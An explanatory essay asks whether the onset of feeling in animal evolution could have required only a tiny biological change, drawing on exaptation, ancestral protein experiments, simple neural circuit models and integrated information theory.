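# Could Feeling Have Begun with a Very Small Biological Change?

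## What does it mean to ask how feeling began?

Sentience is the capacity to have felt states that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as pain, pleasure, hunger, fear and relief. Humans are sentient, and few biologists now doubt that dogs and rats are too. But dogs descend from single-celled organisms, which most people who have considered the matter think felt nothing. If they are right, feeling began at some point between those organisms and dogs. The onset of sentience is the point or period at which feeling first occurred in a lineage. There may have been several onsets, since feeling could have begun separately in the ancestors of vertebrates and in those of octopuses.

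The starting assumption has opponents. Researchers at the University of Lisbon contrast a continuity hypothesis, on which sentience is a primitive property of cellular life, with a discontinuity hypothesis, on which it is an evolutionary innovation. Panpsychists, who attribute some form of experience to matter itself, push the beginning back further than life. Common descent does not decide the matter: it implies that a human and a sea snail share an ancestor, and it leaves open whether that ancestor felt anything. But only if sentience was an innovation is there an onset within the history of animals to ask about. (The word "discontinuity" should not mislead. An innovation can still arrive by degrees.)

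### The terms

The definition of sentience combines phenomenal consciousness and valence, which may occur separately. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience of any kind. Philosophers usually introduce it with a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats: a creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature. Looking at a grey wall or hearing a refrigerator hum is an experience in this sense, even if it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Valence is the positive or negative character of a state. Felt states with valence are called affect, and a sentient being is one capable of affect.

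Experiments on bees illustrate why it is an open question whether valence can occur without feeling. Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness* describes tests in which researchers train insects to associate one colour with a reward and another with something aversive, then present a colour in between. Bees approach the ambiguous colour more readily than usual if they have just had a reward, and more warily if they have just had a bad experience. Something in the bee seems to register how well things are going, but this doesn't show that the bee feels it. The article argues for taking insect pain seriously, yet concedes that in some animals all such states might be nonconscious.

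Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, treats this as a question of whether valence and phenomenal consciousness are parts of one evolved trait or are two separate traits. If they are separate, sentience could have come about in two ways. Neutral experience may have existed first and acquired valence later, or unfelt valence may have steered behaviour for a very long time before any animal felt it.

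Not everyone uses "sentience" in this sense. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, sets aside the connection with pleasure and pain and calls an organism sentient if it can have felt experience of some kind. Lacalli (2025), in *Scaling up from sentience*, applies the word to the first conscious mental state in a lineage, which might have been a "faint glimmer of sensation" or might have included several forms of experience from the start. If sentience in either of these senses is ancient, it takes a further argument to show that pain is ancient too.

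Nociception is easier to define, because nervous systems carry it out whether or not anyone feels it. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* repeats the International Association for the Study of Pain's definition, which is the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli, meaning stimuli that damage tissue or threaten to. When someone touches a hot stove, for example, receptors in the skin fire, a signal runs up the arm to the spinal cord, and motor neurons there pull the hand away. A slower signal goes on to the thalamus and cortex, as Asterisk explains, and the reflex has already started by the time the person feels pain.

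The pain then comes in two waves, because two kinds of nerve fibre carry the signal. *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* reports that signals travel at about 15 metres per second in the fibres behind the first, pricking pain and about 1 metre per second in those behind the burning pain that follows. Travelling the length of an 80-centimetre arm therefore takes the first signal about a twentieth of a second and the second about 0.8 seconds, not counting any processing in the brain.

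Timing alone proves little, since a healthy person does go on to feel the pain. Spinal injuries show more clearly that a reflex can occur without pain. People with a complete spinal cord injury have no sensation from the legs, yet a noxious stimulus to the sole of the foot still makes the hip and knee bend and the foot draw back. *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* concludes that such reflexes are not good evidence of pain, in fish or in people. That seems right, but the lower part of an injured cord is cut off from the brain, while an intact fish's cord is still connected to it. The injury cases therefore weaken one kind of evidence for pain in fish, but they are not evidence that fish feel no pain.

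Nociception is also widespread. In *Animal Pain*, Allen (2004) calls it one of the most primitive sensory capacities, cites neurons specialised for it in a leech and in the sea snail *Aplysia*, and asks whether conscious pain accompanies it even in these animals. If it does not, animals may have detected damage and pulled away from it long before any of them felt pain, and the first creature to feel pain may have inherited much of the apparatus. This possibility is a large part of why a small step seems plausible at first.

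### Size, pace and sharpness

People who ask whether feeling began gradually or abruptly are usually asking several things at once. They may be asking about the size of the change, meaning how much the first feeling animals differed in genes, cells or wiring from their nearest unfeeling relatives. They may be asking about its pace, or how many generations it took. They may also be asking how sharp the onset was, that is, whether there were creatures in which feeling was neither clearly present nor clearly absent.

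The claim that the change was small concerns the last step, the difference between animals just before feeling began and animals just after. Nobody supposes that a single mutation could have made an ancestral sponge feel pain. Much of whatever feeling requires probably took many millions of years to evolve, which is compatible with the last step being small.

Pace covers both the time a lineage takes to build a change and the time the change takes to spread. A mutation arises in one animal in one generation, but it spreads slowly. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a variant that raises reproductive success by a fraction *s* for each copy an animal carries needs about (2/*s*) × ln(2*N*) generations to spread from a single copy to a whole population of *N* animals, provided chance does not eliminate it first. With an advantage of 1 per cent and a population of one million,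 it needs roughly 2,900 generations. A variant with no effect on reproduction takes about 4*N* generations on average, or four million, in the rare cases when it spreads through the whole population.

The sharpness of an onset depends on whether it passes through borderline cases of consciousness. It is graded if it does and categorical if it doesn't. *Borderline consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) defines a borderline case as one in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that there is something it is like to be the creature. There could be a definite fact about whether a nematode worm feels anything even if nobody ever finds out, so ignorance alone doesn't make a case borderline. Faintness doesn't either, since a barely noticeable itch is definitely an itch, and Lacalli's glimmer, however dim, would definitely have been there. Sentience in the narrow sense can also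 be indeterminate in a second way, because a creature might definitely have experiences without there being a definite answer as to whether any of them was good or bad for it.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose a single mutation alters one receptor in a worm-like animal's brain and makes that animal the first in its lineage to find anything unpleasant. The change is tiny and the onset is categorical, but the species may remain a mixture of feeling and unfeeling animals for 2,900 generations. Or suppose a population moves into a new habitat and its nervous system reorganises within a few hundred generations. That is fast by geological standards, but the change can still pass through borderline cases if the intermediate animals have only some of what feeling requires. A build-up of fifty million years might end in a categorical onset, just as water cools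 slowly and then freezes.

In Godfrey-Smith's argument, it is easy to confuse how gradually experience arose with whether it had a sharp beginning. He argues that complex new traits don't appear all at once, so if materialism (the view that the mind is wholly physical) is true, experience must also have arisen gradually, and there must have been stages at which it was partly present and partly absent. Gradual change alone doesn't establish that last conclusion, and Godfrey-Smith sees the difficulty. If experience switched on suddenly while the biology changed smoothly, that would seem dualistic, as though experience were something over and above the physical, unless the biology included something like a phase transition, such as the freezing of water. He grants that this is possible in principle but tries instead to make sense of a graded history.

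If the onset of feeling was categorical, so that every animal either feels something or feels nothing, then somewhere in each sentient lineage an animal that could feel had parents that could not. Offspring rarely differ much from their parents, so the final step must have been small, unless a rare mutation had sweeping effects. But a small step does not imply a categorical onset, because it could also lead from a clear absence of feeling to a borderline case.

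### Where an onset could fall

Cells have existed for at least 3.5 billion years, and even single cells sense their surroundings and respond to them. Nervous systems are much younger, perhaps 600 to 650 million years old. Godfrey-Smith provisionally assumes that they first evolved in animals with a form broadly like that of corals and jellyfish, where they mainly coordinated the movement of body parts. Bilaterally symmetrical animals, which have a left and a right side and usually a head, existed by about 560 million years ago and possibly well before. Insects, snails, octopuses and vertebrates all descend from them. During the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, predators and prey came to depend on quick movement and good senses, including vision, and the first vertebrates appeared. Amniotes, the group that contains reptiles, birds and mammals, date from about 320 million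 years ago, mammals from a little over 200 million and birds from about 150 million. Proposed dates for the onset of feeling range from about 575 million years ago to the time of the early amniotes. *How to Live in the Moment* reports the 575-million-year date and another at the start of the Cambrian, while Lacalli finds that an origin in early amniotes is increasingly accepted for the vertebrate line.

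The hypothesis is that the last step to feeling was very small, wherever on this line it happened. A structure that animals already had would have taken on a new use, which biologists call exaptation, or an unchanged structure would have begun to work in a new context, and something would have felt good or bad for the first time. If so, there may have been no visible difference between the first animals that could feel and their closest relatives that could not.

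## How can an old structure take on a new function?

The gaps between the bones of a newborn mammal's skull help the head through the birth canal. Darwin concluded in 1859 that these gaps came from the way skulls grow and that mammals later took advantage of them in birth. His evidence was that young birds and reptiles have the same gaps, although they only have to get out of a broken egg.

The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) argued in *Exaptation* that biologists were using "adaptation" in two senses. Sometimes it meant a feature that natural selection had built for its present use, and sometimes it meant any feature that helps an organism survive and reproduce, whatever its history. They kept "adaptation" for the first sense and used "exaptation" for a feature that is useful now but that selection did not build for its present use. The skull gaps are an exaptation for birth.

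### Features with another use, and features with none

Many exaptations had an earlier use. In a scenario that Gould and Vrba discuss without endorsing, feathers first kept small dinosaurs warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and flight came last. This also answers an old objection to Darwin, that the first 5 per cent of a wing would have been useless, because a wing too small for flight may have had another use. Gould and Vrba wrote that finding a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle whether feathers came before flight. According to Live Science's *Exaptation*, the earliest feathers belonged to flightless dinosaurs, though their original use is still speculative.

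In another of their examples, the structure hardly changes. The black heron of Africa stands in shallow water and spreads its wings forward like an umbrella, which shades the surface and lets the bird see the fish. Its wings and feathers seem no different from those of closely related herons that don't hunt this way. The evolutionary change was in the behaviour and the nervous control behind it.

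Other exaptations come from features that selection never favoured for anything. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, used architecture to explain this. A builder who sets a dome on rounded arches cannot avoid leaving tapering triangular spaces between the arches, called spandrels. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaicists used each of these spaces for a picture of an evangelist, which fits so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the spaces for the pictures.

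Their best biological case comes from the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, who studied a pattern of diverging lines that recurs in the shells of many molluscs. In most species the pattern seems to do nothing. Some clams are coloured with it even though they live buried in sediment, where it can't be seen. In one oddly flattened clam, *Corculum cardissa*, the same pattern forms translucent windows in an otherwise opaque shell, and algae live underneath them.

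Biologists now call any such by-product a spandrel, and a spandrel that acquires a use is also an exaptation. Gould later defended the term "spandrel" in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*. One of his examples is the umbilicus, the hollow that a coiling shell leaves around its axis, where some snails brood their young.

Gould and Lewontin were mainly warning biologists against using a feature's current function to infer why it arose. The warning also applies to accounts of exaptation. Inventing a past in which an organ took on a new function is about as easy as inventing one in which selection shaped it for its current function from the start, and Gould and Vrba concede that a feature's history is harder to establish than its present usefulness.

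### Did every adaptation begin as an exaptation?

Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) rejects the word "exaptation". Penguins swim with wings that their ancestors used for flying, and selection has modified those wings for swimming. On this view, the change of function needs no special name. The objection applies widely, because nearly every complex organ descends from something that once did a different job. If a change of job makes an exaptation, nearly every adaptation began as one and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

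Gould and Vrba had a reply available, because they expected most complex features to be mixtures. A structure seldom suits a new use perfectly at first, and selection then refines it. The basic arrangement of bones in the limbs of land vertebrates is an exaptation for walking, since it was there before anything walked, while many details of bone shape and muscle are later adaptations to life on land. In the same way a penguin's having wings at all is an exaptation for swimming, and their flipper-like shape is an adaptation. This seems to me<br>

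to answer most of the objection. As a label for whole organs the word does little work, but it is useful for single steps in an organ's history.

For the onset of feeling, the step is what matters. Selection can favour an effect only after some animal shows it, at least in a weak form, so the very first occurrence of an effect owes nothing to selection for that effect. However useful feeling may have become, the first feeling must have come from parts that were there for other reasons, plus whatever mutation or change of circumstances came last. (Whether feeling itself then counts as an adaptation, an exaptation or a by-product depends partly, as Mikhalevich notes, on how one delimits the trait.)

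### How small the step can be

Biochemists can rebuild ancient proteins to learn how much had to change at such a step, which fossils rarely show. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order a gene specifies. Researchers compare the chains in living species, build a family tree, infer the most probable chain at each branching point and synthesise a gene for it. Cells in culture then make the protein. Researchers can also introduce the historical changes into the ancestral protein one at a time and see what each does.

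Anderson, Whitney and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Evolution of an ancient protein function involved in organized multicellularity in animals* to study a protein that orients dividing cells. A cell that divides along a sheet of tissue enlarges the sheet, while one that divides across it can send a daughter cell out of it. The direction of division depends on how the spindle, the bundle of fibres that pulls the chromosomes apart, is oriented. In many animal cells, a part of the protein called the GK domain links the spindle to Pins, a marker protein at the edge of the cell. The domain closely resembles guanylate kinase, an enzyme found in all forms of life that transfers phosphate groups between small molecules.

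The team used 224 related sequences to infer the enzyme as it was just before its gene duplicated, and an early GK domain that descended from one of the copies. They tested both in fly cells that lacked the usual spindle-orienting protein. The ancestral enzyme catalyzed its reaction but did not bind Pins or align the spindle. The early GK domain had lost its enzyme activity, but it bound Pins and aligned the spindle well.

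Seventy-one amino acids had changed between the two proteins. Anderson and colleagues chose five of these changes, based on their position in the molecule and their persistence in later species, and put each one separately into the ancestral enzyme. A single change, from serine to proline, nearly eliminated the enzyme's activity, made the protein bind Pins, and was enough to align spindles in living cells. Another change, three positions away, also made the protein bind Pins but left some enzyme activity. The other three had no such effect.

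The surface that binds Pins is largely the site where the enzyme already held its small target molecule, which part of Pins happens to resemble. Both of the effective changes are in a hinge. The enzyme closes around its target, and the team proposes that the altered hinge keeps the protein open, leaving room for the much larger Pins. The ancestral sequences are estimates, but when the team substituted the next most probable amino acid at every uncertain position, the enzyme still failed to bind Pins and the GK domain still bound it.

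These tests used Pins from modern flies, and Pins appears to be younger than the GK domain. In *Salpingoeca rosetta*, a single-celled relative of animals that can form colonies, the GK domain binds fly Pins but shows no binding to the species' own version of Pins. So the domain could probably bind Pins before a suitable form of it existed. Once that form evolved, the domain would have begun to orient spindles without changing.

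Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, gained its structure in a similar way. It consists of four units, two each of two kinds, and when one unit binds oxygen the others bind it more readily. This cooperativity helps blood load oxygen in the lungs or gills and release it elsewhere. In *Origin of complexity in hemoglobin evolution* (2020), Pillai, Chandler and colleagues traced the protein from a single unit to a pair and then to the four-part form. Forty-five changes separate the pair from the four-part form of early jawed vertebrates. Introducing just two of them into the ancestral pair made its units assemble into fours, lowered its affinity for oxygen two- to threefold and gave it weak cooperativity.

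The cooperativity is the least secure of these results. Pillai and colleagues' measurement was too imprecise to rule out slight cooperativity in the ancestral pair, and the cooperativity vanished when they added two more of the historical changes. The assembly into fours has held up better. Cortez-Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry facilitated the evolution of heterospecificity and high-order stoichiometry in vertebrate hemoglobin*, found that replacing one glutamine with a bulky tryptophan is enough to produce it. The tryptophan fits into an existing dent on the facing unit, and because the complex is symmetrical, the replacement appears four times. But when the team put this change and a neighbouring one into the older single-unit ancestor, the units stayed separate. The change worked only in a protein that already formed pairs, and *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years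 Later* suggests that the pairing may have brought no benefit when it arose.

Haemoglobin also responds to organic phosphates, small molecules that bind in its central cavity and loosen its hold on oxygen. In *Origins of allostery in vertebrate hemoglobin evolution*, Cortez-Romero, Bautista and colleagues (2026) found that two changes make the ancestral pair responsive, one that joins two pairs into a group of four and one in the cavity. With only those two changes, however, the phosphate tightens the hold on oxygen. The modern response takes at least four changes. Most of what it requires is far older, since related proteins were already changing shape when they bound oxygen about a billion years earlier. The researchers call these prerequisites "biochemical spandrels".

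A count of one or two changes covers only the last step in a longer series. *Puzzles in modern biology. II. Language, cancer and the recursive processes* (Frank, 2016) describes the same pattern in tumours, where each change alters the context for the next. A single late change could in principle set off rapid growth, but only after many earlier changes had accumulated unnoticed.

### New places and new partners

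Sometimes a protein can take on a new function while barely changing. The lens of the eye is full of proteins called crystallins, which keep it clear and bend light. In the 1980s biochemists discovered that some crystallins are ordinary metabolic enzymes. One of the main crystallins in ducks is lactate dehydrogenase, which takes part in energy metabolism elsewhere in the body. The same gene makes it in both places. Evolution mainly changed how the gene is controlled, so that lens cells produce the enzyme in huge quantities. At that concentration it helps focus light, a function unrelated to the reaction it speeds up.

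An enzyme can also take on a new function by combining with another protein. Gould and Vrba describe an enzyme that makes one sugar compound in the liver and other organs. In the mammary gland during lactation, it combines with a protein called α-lactalbumin and makes lactose, the sugar in milk, instead. α-Lactalbumin is an altered copy of lysozyme, an enzyme that kills bacteria.

The nervous system also contains parts that existed before it did. Proteins with GK domains help to organise synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to other cells. Anderson and colleagues found GK domains in single-celled organisms, which have no neurons. Sponges have no neurons either, but they have genes for many of the proteins that support the receiving side of a synapse in other animals. Some of these proteins may first have helped cells stick together. It would not be very surprising if the neural structures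 that researchers propose as precursors of feeling had also existed before anything felt.

Researchers can measure each of these new functions from outside, by recording the angle of a spindle, the oxygen that a protein takes up or the light that passes through a lens. They can also explain the result from the chemistry, as with the hinge that leaves room for Pins. But nobody can measure whether a mutation has made a worm begin to feel. If feeling arises from its parts in the way that oxygen transport does, the experiments make it credible that the last step to feeling was small, but they cannot establish that feeling does arise that way.

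## Can a very small change produce a difference in kind?

One altered amino acid was enough to give an ancient enzyme a job it had never had. Wladimir Alonso, who works on methods for comparing the welfare of different species, thinks the beginning of feeling may have been a step of roughly that size. He explained why in 2026, in an online exchange with a reader, Vasco Grilo, under a post he had written with his colleague Cynthia Schuck. The argument is scattered over several comments. Put in order, it goes like this:

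1. The capacities that support sentience can vary continuously. Nociception, memory, learning and a good deal of information processing may all have existed in ancestors that felt nothing.
2. Evolution can co-opt existing structures and capacities for a new role.
3. In a complex system, a small difference can sometimes make a new causal process possible.
4. Feeling is a process of this sort. At any given time, either something feels good or bad for an animal or nothing does.
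5. So the onset of sentience may have needed only a very small biological change, or a change of context that let existing mechanisms do something new.
6. So there need not be an obvious biological marker that separates the first sentient animals from their closest unfeeling relatives.

Alonso presents this as his personal view. He and Schuck use the Welfare Footprint Framework, which measures welfare by how long animals spend in states of different intensity. He stresses that the framework is neutral on whether sentience is categorical or graded.

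The first two premises look fairly safe. The fourth is the contentious one, and Alonso offers it as a hypothesis. He suggests that affective states at some point became part of the system that controls behaviour, as a common currency in which an animal could compare signals and memories. He also points out that graded evidence can concern an all-or-nothing fact. Astronomers may be 20, 70 or 99 per cent confident that a distant star has a planet, but the planet is either there or not. That answers one objection to the fourth premise without giving any reason to believe it. (The fifth step could survive without it, but a small change that led only to a borderline case would not have produced a difference in kind.)

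The third premise is about complex systems in general, and simple mathematics is enough to check it.

### Two circuits that excite themselves

Picture a group of neurons that excite one another. Let *x* be the group's activity above or below its usual level, and let *w* be the strength with which that activity feeds back on itself. A common simple model is

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + tanh(*wx*)

The left side is the rate at which activity changes. The term −*x* makes activity die away. The term tanh(*wx*) is the feedback, which is close to *wx* when activity is low and levels off at 1 or −1 when activity is high, because neurons have a maximum firing rate. Without feedback, activity would fall to 37 per cent of its starting value in one unit of time, which is perhaps 10 milliseconds in a real neuron.

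Activity holds steady when the two terms cancel. If *w* is 0.99, that happens only at zero, and every disturbance eventually fades. If *w* is 1.01, zero is no longer stable. The slightest disturbance grows until activity settles at about +0.17 or −0.17, depending on the direction of the push. Both of these states are attractors, meaning that activity returns to them after small disturbances. A bifurcation is a change in which attractors a system has, caused by a small change in one of its parameters. Here, increasing the strength of the feedback by 2 per cent replaced one attractor, at zero, with two.

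The stronger circuit differs in kind in one respect, because it can hold a trace of the last push indefinitely. But the new states move away from zero gradually as *w* rises above 1. Just above *w* = 1, their distance from zero is about √(3(*w* − 1)), which is only 0.017 when *w* is 1.0001. The distance reaches 0.5 by *w* = 1.1.

A second model behaves quite differently:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx* + *x*³ − *x*⁵

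Here *r* is the balance between decay and feedback at low activity. Small disturbances die out when *r* is negative and grow when it is positive. The cubic term speeds up the growth as activity rises, and the last term stops it.

If the circuit starts at rest and *r* rises slowly, activity is still 0 at *r* = −0.01. At +0.01, any disturbance, however slight, grows until activity reaches about 1 (or −1, since the equation is symmetrical). If *r* then returns to −0.01, activity stays close to 1. It falls to about 0.71 as *r* approaches −0.25 and collapses to 0 only when *r* drops below −0.25.

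The numbers come from the equation's steady states. Apart from zero, these satisfy *x*² = (1 ± √(1 + 4*r*))/2. The plus sign gives the active state, and when *r* is between −0.25 and 0, the minus sign gives a tipping point between rest and activity. Below −0.25 the square root has no real value, so there is no active state.

When *r* is between −0.25 and 0, the circuit's state depends on its history. At *r* = −0.1, a stimulus that pushes activity above 0.34 makes it rise to 0.94, while after a weaker push the activity fades. Two animals with identical circuits could therefore differ in their activity just because one had met a strong stimulus. This is a fairly literal example of an unchanged structure doing something new in a new context.

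The third premise is therefore true. However, neither model describes feeling, and the first equation is equally a simple model of how iron becomes magnetised. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has linked feeling to attractors in the brain, but that link needs a separate argument.

The models also raise a difficulty for Alonso's last step. With the first circuit, an animal just past the threshold would have no conspicuous marker, but it would also have changed very little. With the second, the change is large, and anyone recording from the neurons would notice it. But the change is in activity, and an anatomist who compared a circuit at *r* = −0.01 with one at +0.01 might find no difference. The claim about markers is most plausible if it concerns anatomy, which is also most of what fossils can preserve.

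### Is anything in a nervous system all-or-nothing?

Alonso's example of a sharp event with a smooth cause was the nerve impulse. The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside, and incoming signals raise and lower this voltage. If it rises to around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane let in sodium, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels, and within about a millisecond the inside becomes positive. If the voltage doesn't rise that far, it falls back to its resting level. Alonso claimed only that gradual change in the underlying biology does not rule out sentience being categorical, not that the example proves it is.

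Grilo answered that impulses aren't categorical either. The voltage varies continuously, and people decide which changes count as an impulse. The difference between two recordings could be arbitrarily small, yet one might contain a string of impulses and the other a string of changes that fall just short of counting.

Physiology largely supports Grilo here. The standard equations for the squid's giant nerve fibre allow impulses of every intermediate height. At low temperatures these occur only within an extremely narrow range of stimulus strengths, so nobody normally sees them, but experimenters have produced graded impulses by warming the fibre. The impulse is therefore all-or-nothing only for practical purposes, and is not an example of the strict division required by someone who holds that an animal must either feel something or feel nothing, with no exceptions even in principle.

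Phase transitions have the same weakness, as Grilo also said. Schwitzgebel (2021), in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*, observes that freezing water and a snapping beam both pass through intermediate states if one looks closely enough. The second circuit does too. At *r* = 0.01, after a disturbance of 0.01, activity takes about 226 units of time to reach 0.3 and then only about 6 more to reach 0.9. On a slow chart recorder, the rise from 0.3 to 0.9 would look like a vertical line, but activity passes through every value in between. Some properties do have sharp edges, and Schwitzgebel gives the examples of an electron's being in its lowest orbital and a number's being exactly four. But the usual candidates for the basis of consciousness, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information, are not much like either.

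Grilo also doubts that an arbitrarily small difference in a complex system can start a new causal process, though he agrees that a small one can. If sentience is categorical, two animals could in principle match in every respect except for a difference of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent in a single measure, and only one of them would feel anything. This troubles him partly because only one of them might then count morally. Alonso accepts that such a pair could exist near the threshold and does not find the idea incoherent.

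He could have added that inheritance comes in units. The smallest genetic difference between a parent and its offspring is one letter of DNA, so no lineage ever had to begin feeling through an infinitesimal genetic change. This makes the history somewhat less strange, but it doesn't affect the principle, because temperature, food and chance alter brains by amounts with no smallest unit.

The circuits partly support each side on the principle. The first circuit has one attractor at *w* = 0.999999 and two at *w* = 1.000001. A smooth system can therefore have a property with an exact boundary, and an arbitrarily small difference can determine which side of it the system is on. But the number of attractors depends on what the circuit would do if it ran undisturbed forever. Over any fixed period, two circuits that differ very slightly and start from the same activity behave almost alike.

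Suppose two versions of the first circuit both start with an activity of 0.17. With *w* = 1.01, the activity stays there, but with *w* = 0.99 it drops to 0.14 after ten units of time (a tenth of a second if each unit is 10 milliseconds) and to 0.05 after a hundred. The closer the two values of *w* are, the closer the gap at any given moment is to zero. If the first circuit were in pain during that tenth of a second and the second were not, the pain would have made almost no difference to anything the circuit did. Grilo made the related point that whether a neuron has fired depends on what happens over a stretch of time, whereas an animal either feels something at a given moment or doesn't.

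Cases like this make a sudden onset look dualistic to Godfrey-Smith. The second circuit shows that neurons could produce the phase transition he asks for, so his suspicion can be answered in principle. We would still need to show that feeling began at such a transition and not during the gradual change between transitions.

Schwitzgebel thinks a sudden onset of feeling is hard to defend, whether or not other capacities changed with it. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so one can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If feeling arrived with a change like that, one would expect many capacities to have changed at once, but the capacities of living animals form more or less a continuum. If feeling began suddenly while memory, attention and planning stayed nearly the same, then it did almost nothing, and it is hard to see what evidence of it anyone could find.

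Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, also argues against a binary switch from unconscious to conscious. Neuroscientists have found no species at which brains begin to work in a fundamentally different way, and brains usually tolerate small changes to their structure. A binary switch would also mean that two unconscious parents once had a fully conscious child, which Tomasik finds implausible.

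That image is striking largely because of the word "fully". The child might have had only a very faint feeling, which would make the family seem less peculiar. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, because it treats the first consciousness like a first penny, tiny but definitely more than nothing. He objects that it's hard to say which animal would have had so little consciousness. A lizard sees a great deal, so a lizard with only one grey dot of visual experience would be odd. This is a good objection to the view as an account of visual experience, but it is weaker against an account of sentience in the narrow sense, because the first bad feeling could have been a single vague discomfort in an animal with excellent eyes that saw without experiencing anything.

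A system can be resilient over most of its range and fragile near a bifurcation. When the second circuit is resting at *r* = −0.2, raising *r* by 0.02 leaves it at rest, but the same increase from −0.01 switches it to the active state. A few small changes could therefore have had large effects even though brains tolerate most small changes, but that tolerance suggests such changes were rare.

The exchange ended without agreement. Alonso conceded that using another analogy had been a mistake. He thought the crux was whether sentience is a matter of human convention, and said that if he came to believe it was, he would stop treating it as a scientific yes-or-no question. Grilo does regard it as a convention, and he thinks the same of being a planet. Astronomers have to pick a definition, and one extra kilogram can then make a body count as a planet. He also agrees with the philosopher Keith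 Frankish that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist. On that view, there is no further fact for a sharp boundary to mark, and no discovery about neurons would reveal one. So the two could agree on all the biology and still disagree about the fourth premise.

### Cutting connections one at a time

A defender of that premise would do better with a theory that ties experience to something with exact boundaries. Integrated information theory comes close. It identifies experience with a system's power to influence itself as a whole, and Tononi and Koch (2014) describe in *Consciousness* how to measure this power. One first calculates how much information the present state of a set of neurons carries about the set's own past and future states, then divides the set in the way that loses the least of this information. The amount lost is the set's integrated information, written Φ. If nothing is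 lost, the set is only a collection of parts.

The calculation has to cover every candidate set because sets can overlap. Among overlapping sets, the theory counts only the one with the highest Φ as conscious, and calls it a complex. Two people in conversation influence each other, so together they have a Φ above zero, but each brain contains a complex with a far higher Φ. On this theory, there are therefore two experiences and no third one belonging to the pair.

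This winner-takes-all rule, the exclusion postulate, produces a sharp threshold. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the human brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if the traffic through them were gradually reduced, at some point a minimal further reduction would split one mind into two. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the whole brain starts with a Φ of 8, each hemisphere alone has a Φ of 5, and every severed fibre lowers the whole brain's Φ by the same tiny amount. After 75 million cuts, the whole brain's Φ has also fallen to 5. The next cut lowers it by no more than any earlier one did, but each hemisphere now has a higher Φ than the whole, so the person becomes two subjects.

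The theory also ties experience to what a system could do, not only to what it is doing. According to Tononi and Koch, a neuron that happens to be silent contributes to experience, while one that a drug has disabled does not, though neither is firing. Two brains with identical activity could therefore differ in experience. On this theory, the odd result about the two circuits that behave alike for a tenth of a second follows from what experience is. People disagree about whether that makes the result acceptable or counts against the theory.

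*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares several networks of six simple units, all in the same state, that differ only in their wiring. In one, each unit passes its state to the next around a ring, and the whole ring is a complex with a low Φ of 7.65. In another, the units form a lattice with varied connections, and Φ is 6,747, nearly nine hundred times as high. In a slightly modified lattice, the main complex includes only four of the six units. All six together are still integrated to some degree, but less than the four, so under the theory's exclusion rule the full set experiences nothing.

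The 2014 version of the theory uses one number, Φ, both to select the complex and to measure how much it experiences. Under that version, the dividing brain would go from one mind with a Φ of 5 to two with 5 each, and no value would jump. The 2022 version uses one quantity to select the complex and another, which can be enormously larger, to measure the amount of experience. That amount can therefore jump when the selection changes.

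The ring is more relevant to how experience could begin. Cutting any one of its links turns it into a chain, in which influence runs only forwards. Tononi and Koch hold that purely feed-forward networks have a Φ of exactly zero, however intelligently they behave. Restoring one connection would therefore take the six units from no joint experience to some. But real connections vary in strength, and since Φ depends on the weakest point of a system, a very weak link should give a Φ only just above zero. Experience would then grow from zero, like the new states of the first circuit.

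*Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) also found an intermediate zone, using a related measure in a simulation of coupled oscillators. The oscillators had no integrated information when they ran out of step and little when they moved in lockstep. Integrated information peaked in a fairly narrow band between the two. Stronger coupling can therefore reduce integration as well as raise it, which complicates the idea that a nervous system simply crosses a threshold as its connections multiply.

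None of this gives Alonso quite the onset he has in mind. Tononi and Koch describe consciousness as graded, and they accept that a light sensor wired to a one-bit memory would have a trace of it. If so, experience is far older than animals, and a small change in an early nervous system could at most have replaced many tiny subjects with one larger subject. In one of their examples, noise weakens the connections within a network until it breaks into five small complexes, each with a Φ of 0.19, while the network as a whole has only 0.03. The reverse process might be how an animal first came to have experiences of its own. But Φ measures the amount of experience, not whether any of it is pleasant or unpleasant, so the change need not have been the beginning of sentience.

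Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, shows that the theory allows a system to be conscious while an exact physical duplicate is not. The same cluster of neurons may have more integrated information than any system it overlaps with in one brain, but belong to a larger system that has more in another. The cluster's own experience could thus begin through a change of context alone, such as the weakening of a connection outside it. Blackmon regards this as a problem because the theory's proponents say that consciousness is intrinsic to the system that has it. He argues that they can keep that claim only by giving up the exclusion postulate, which prevents overlapping systems from both being conscious. The theory would then also lose its sharp split between one mind and two.

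Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) reject the sharp lines in *Counting Subjects*, arguing that there can be no definite answer to whether a system contains no subject or one, or one subject or several. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objects to what integrated information theory counts as conscious. Simple logic gates in a row have a tiny Φ however long the row is, but a square grid of *n* such gates has a Φ of about √*n*, or roughly 1,000 for a million gates. Aaronson finds it incredible that rearranging a line into a grid should light "the spark of Mind". Anyone who agrees will give little weight to what the theory implies about the first nervous systems.

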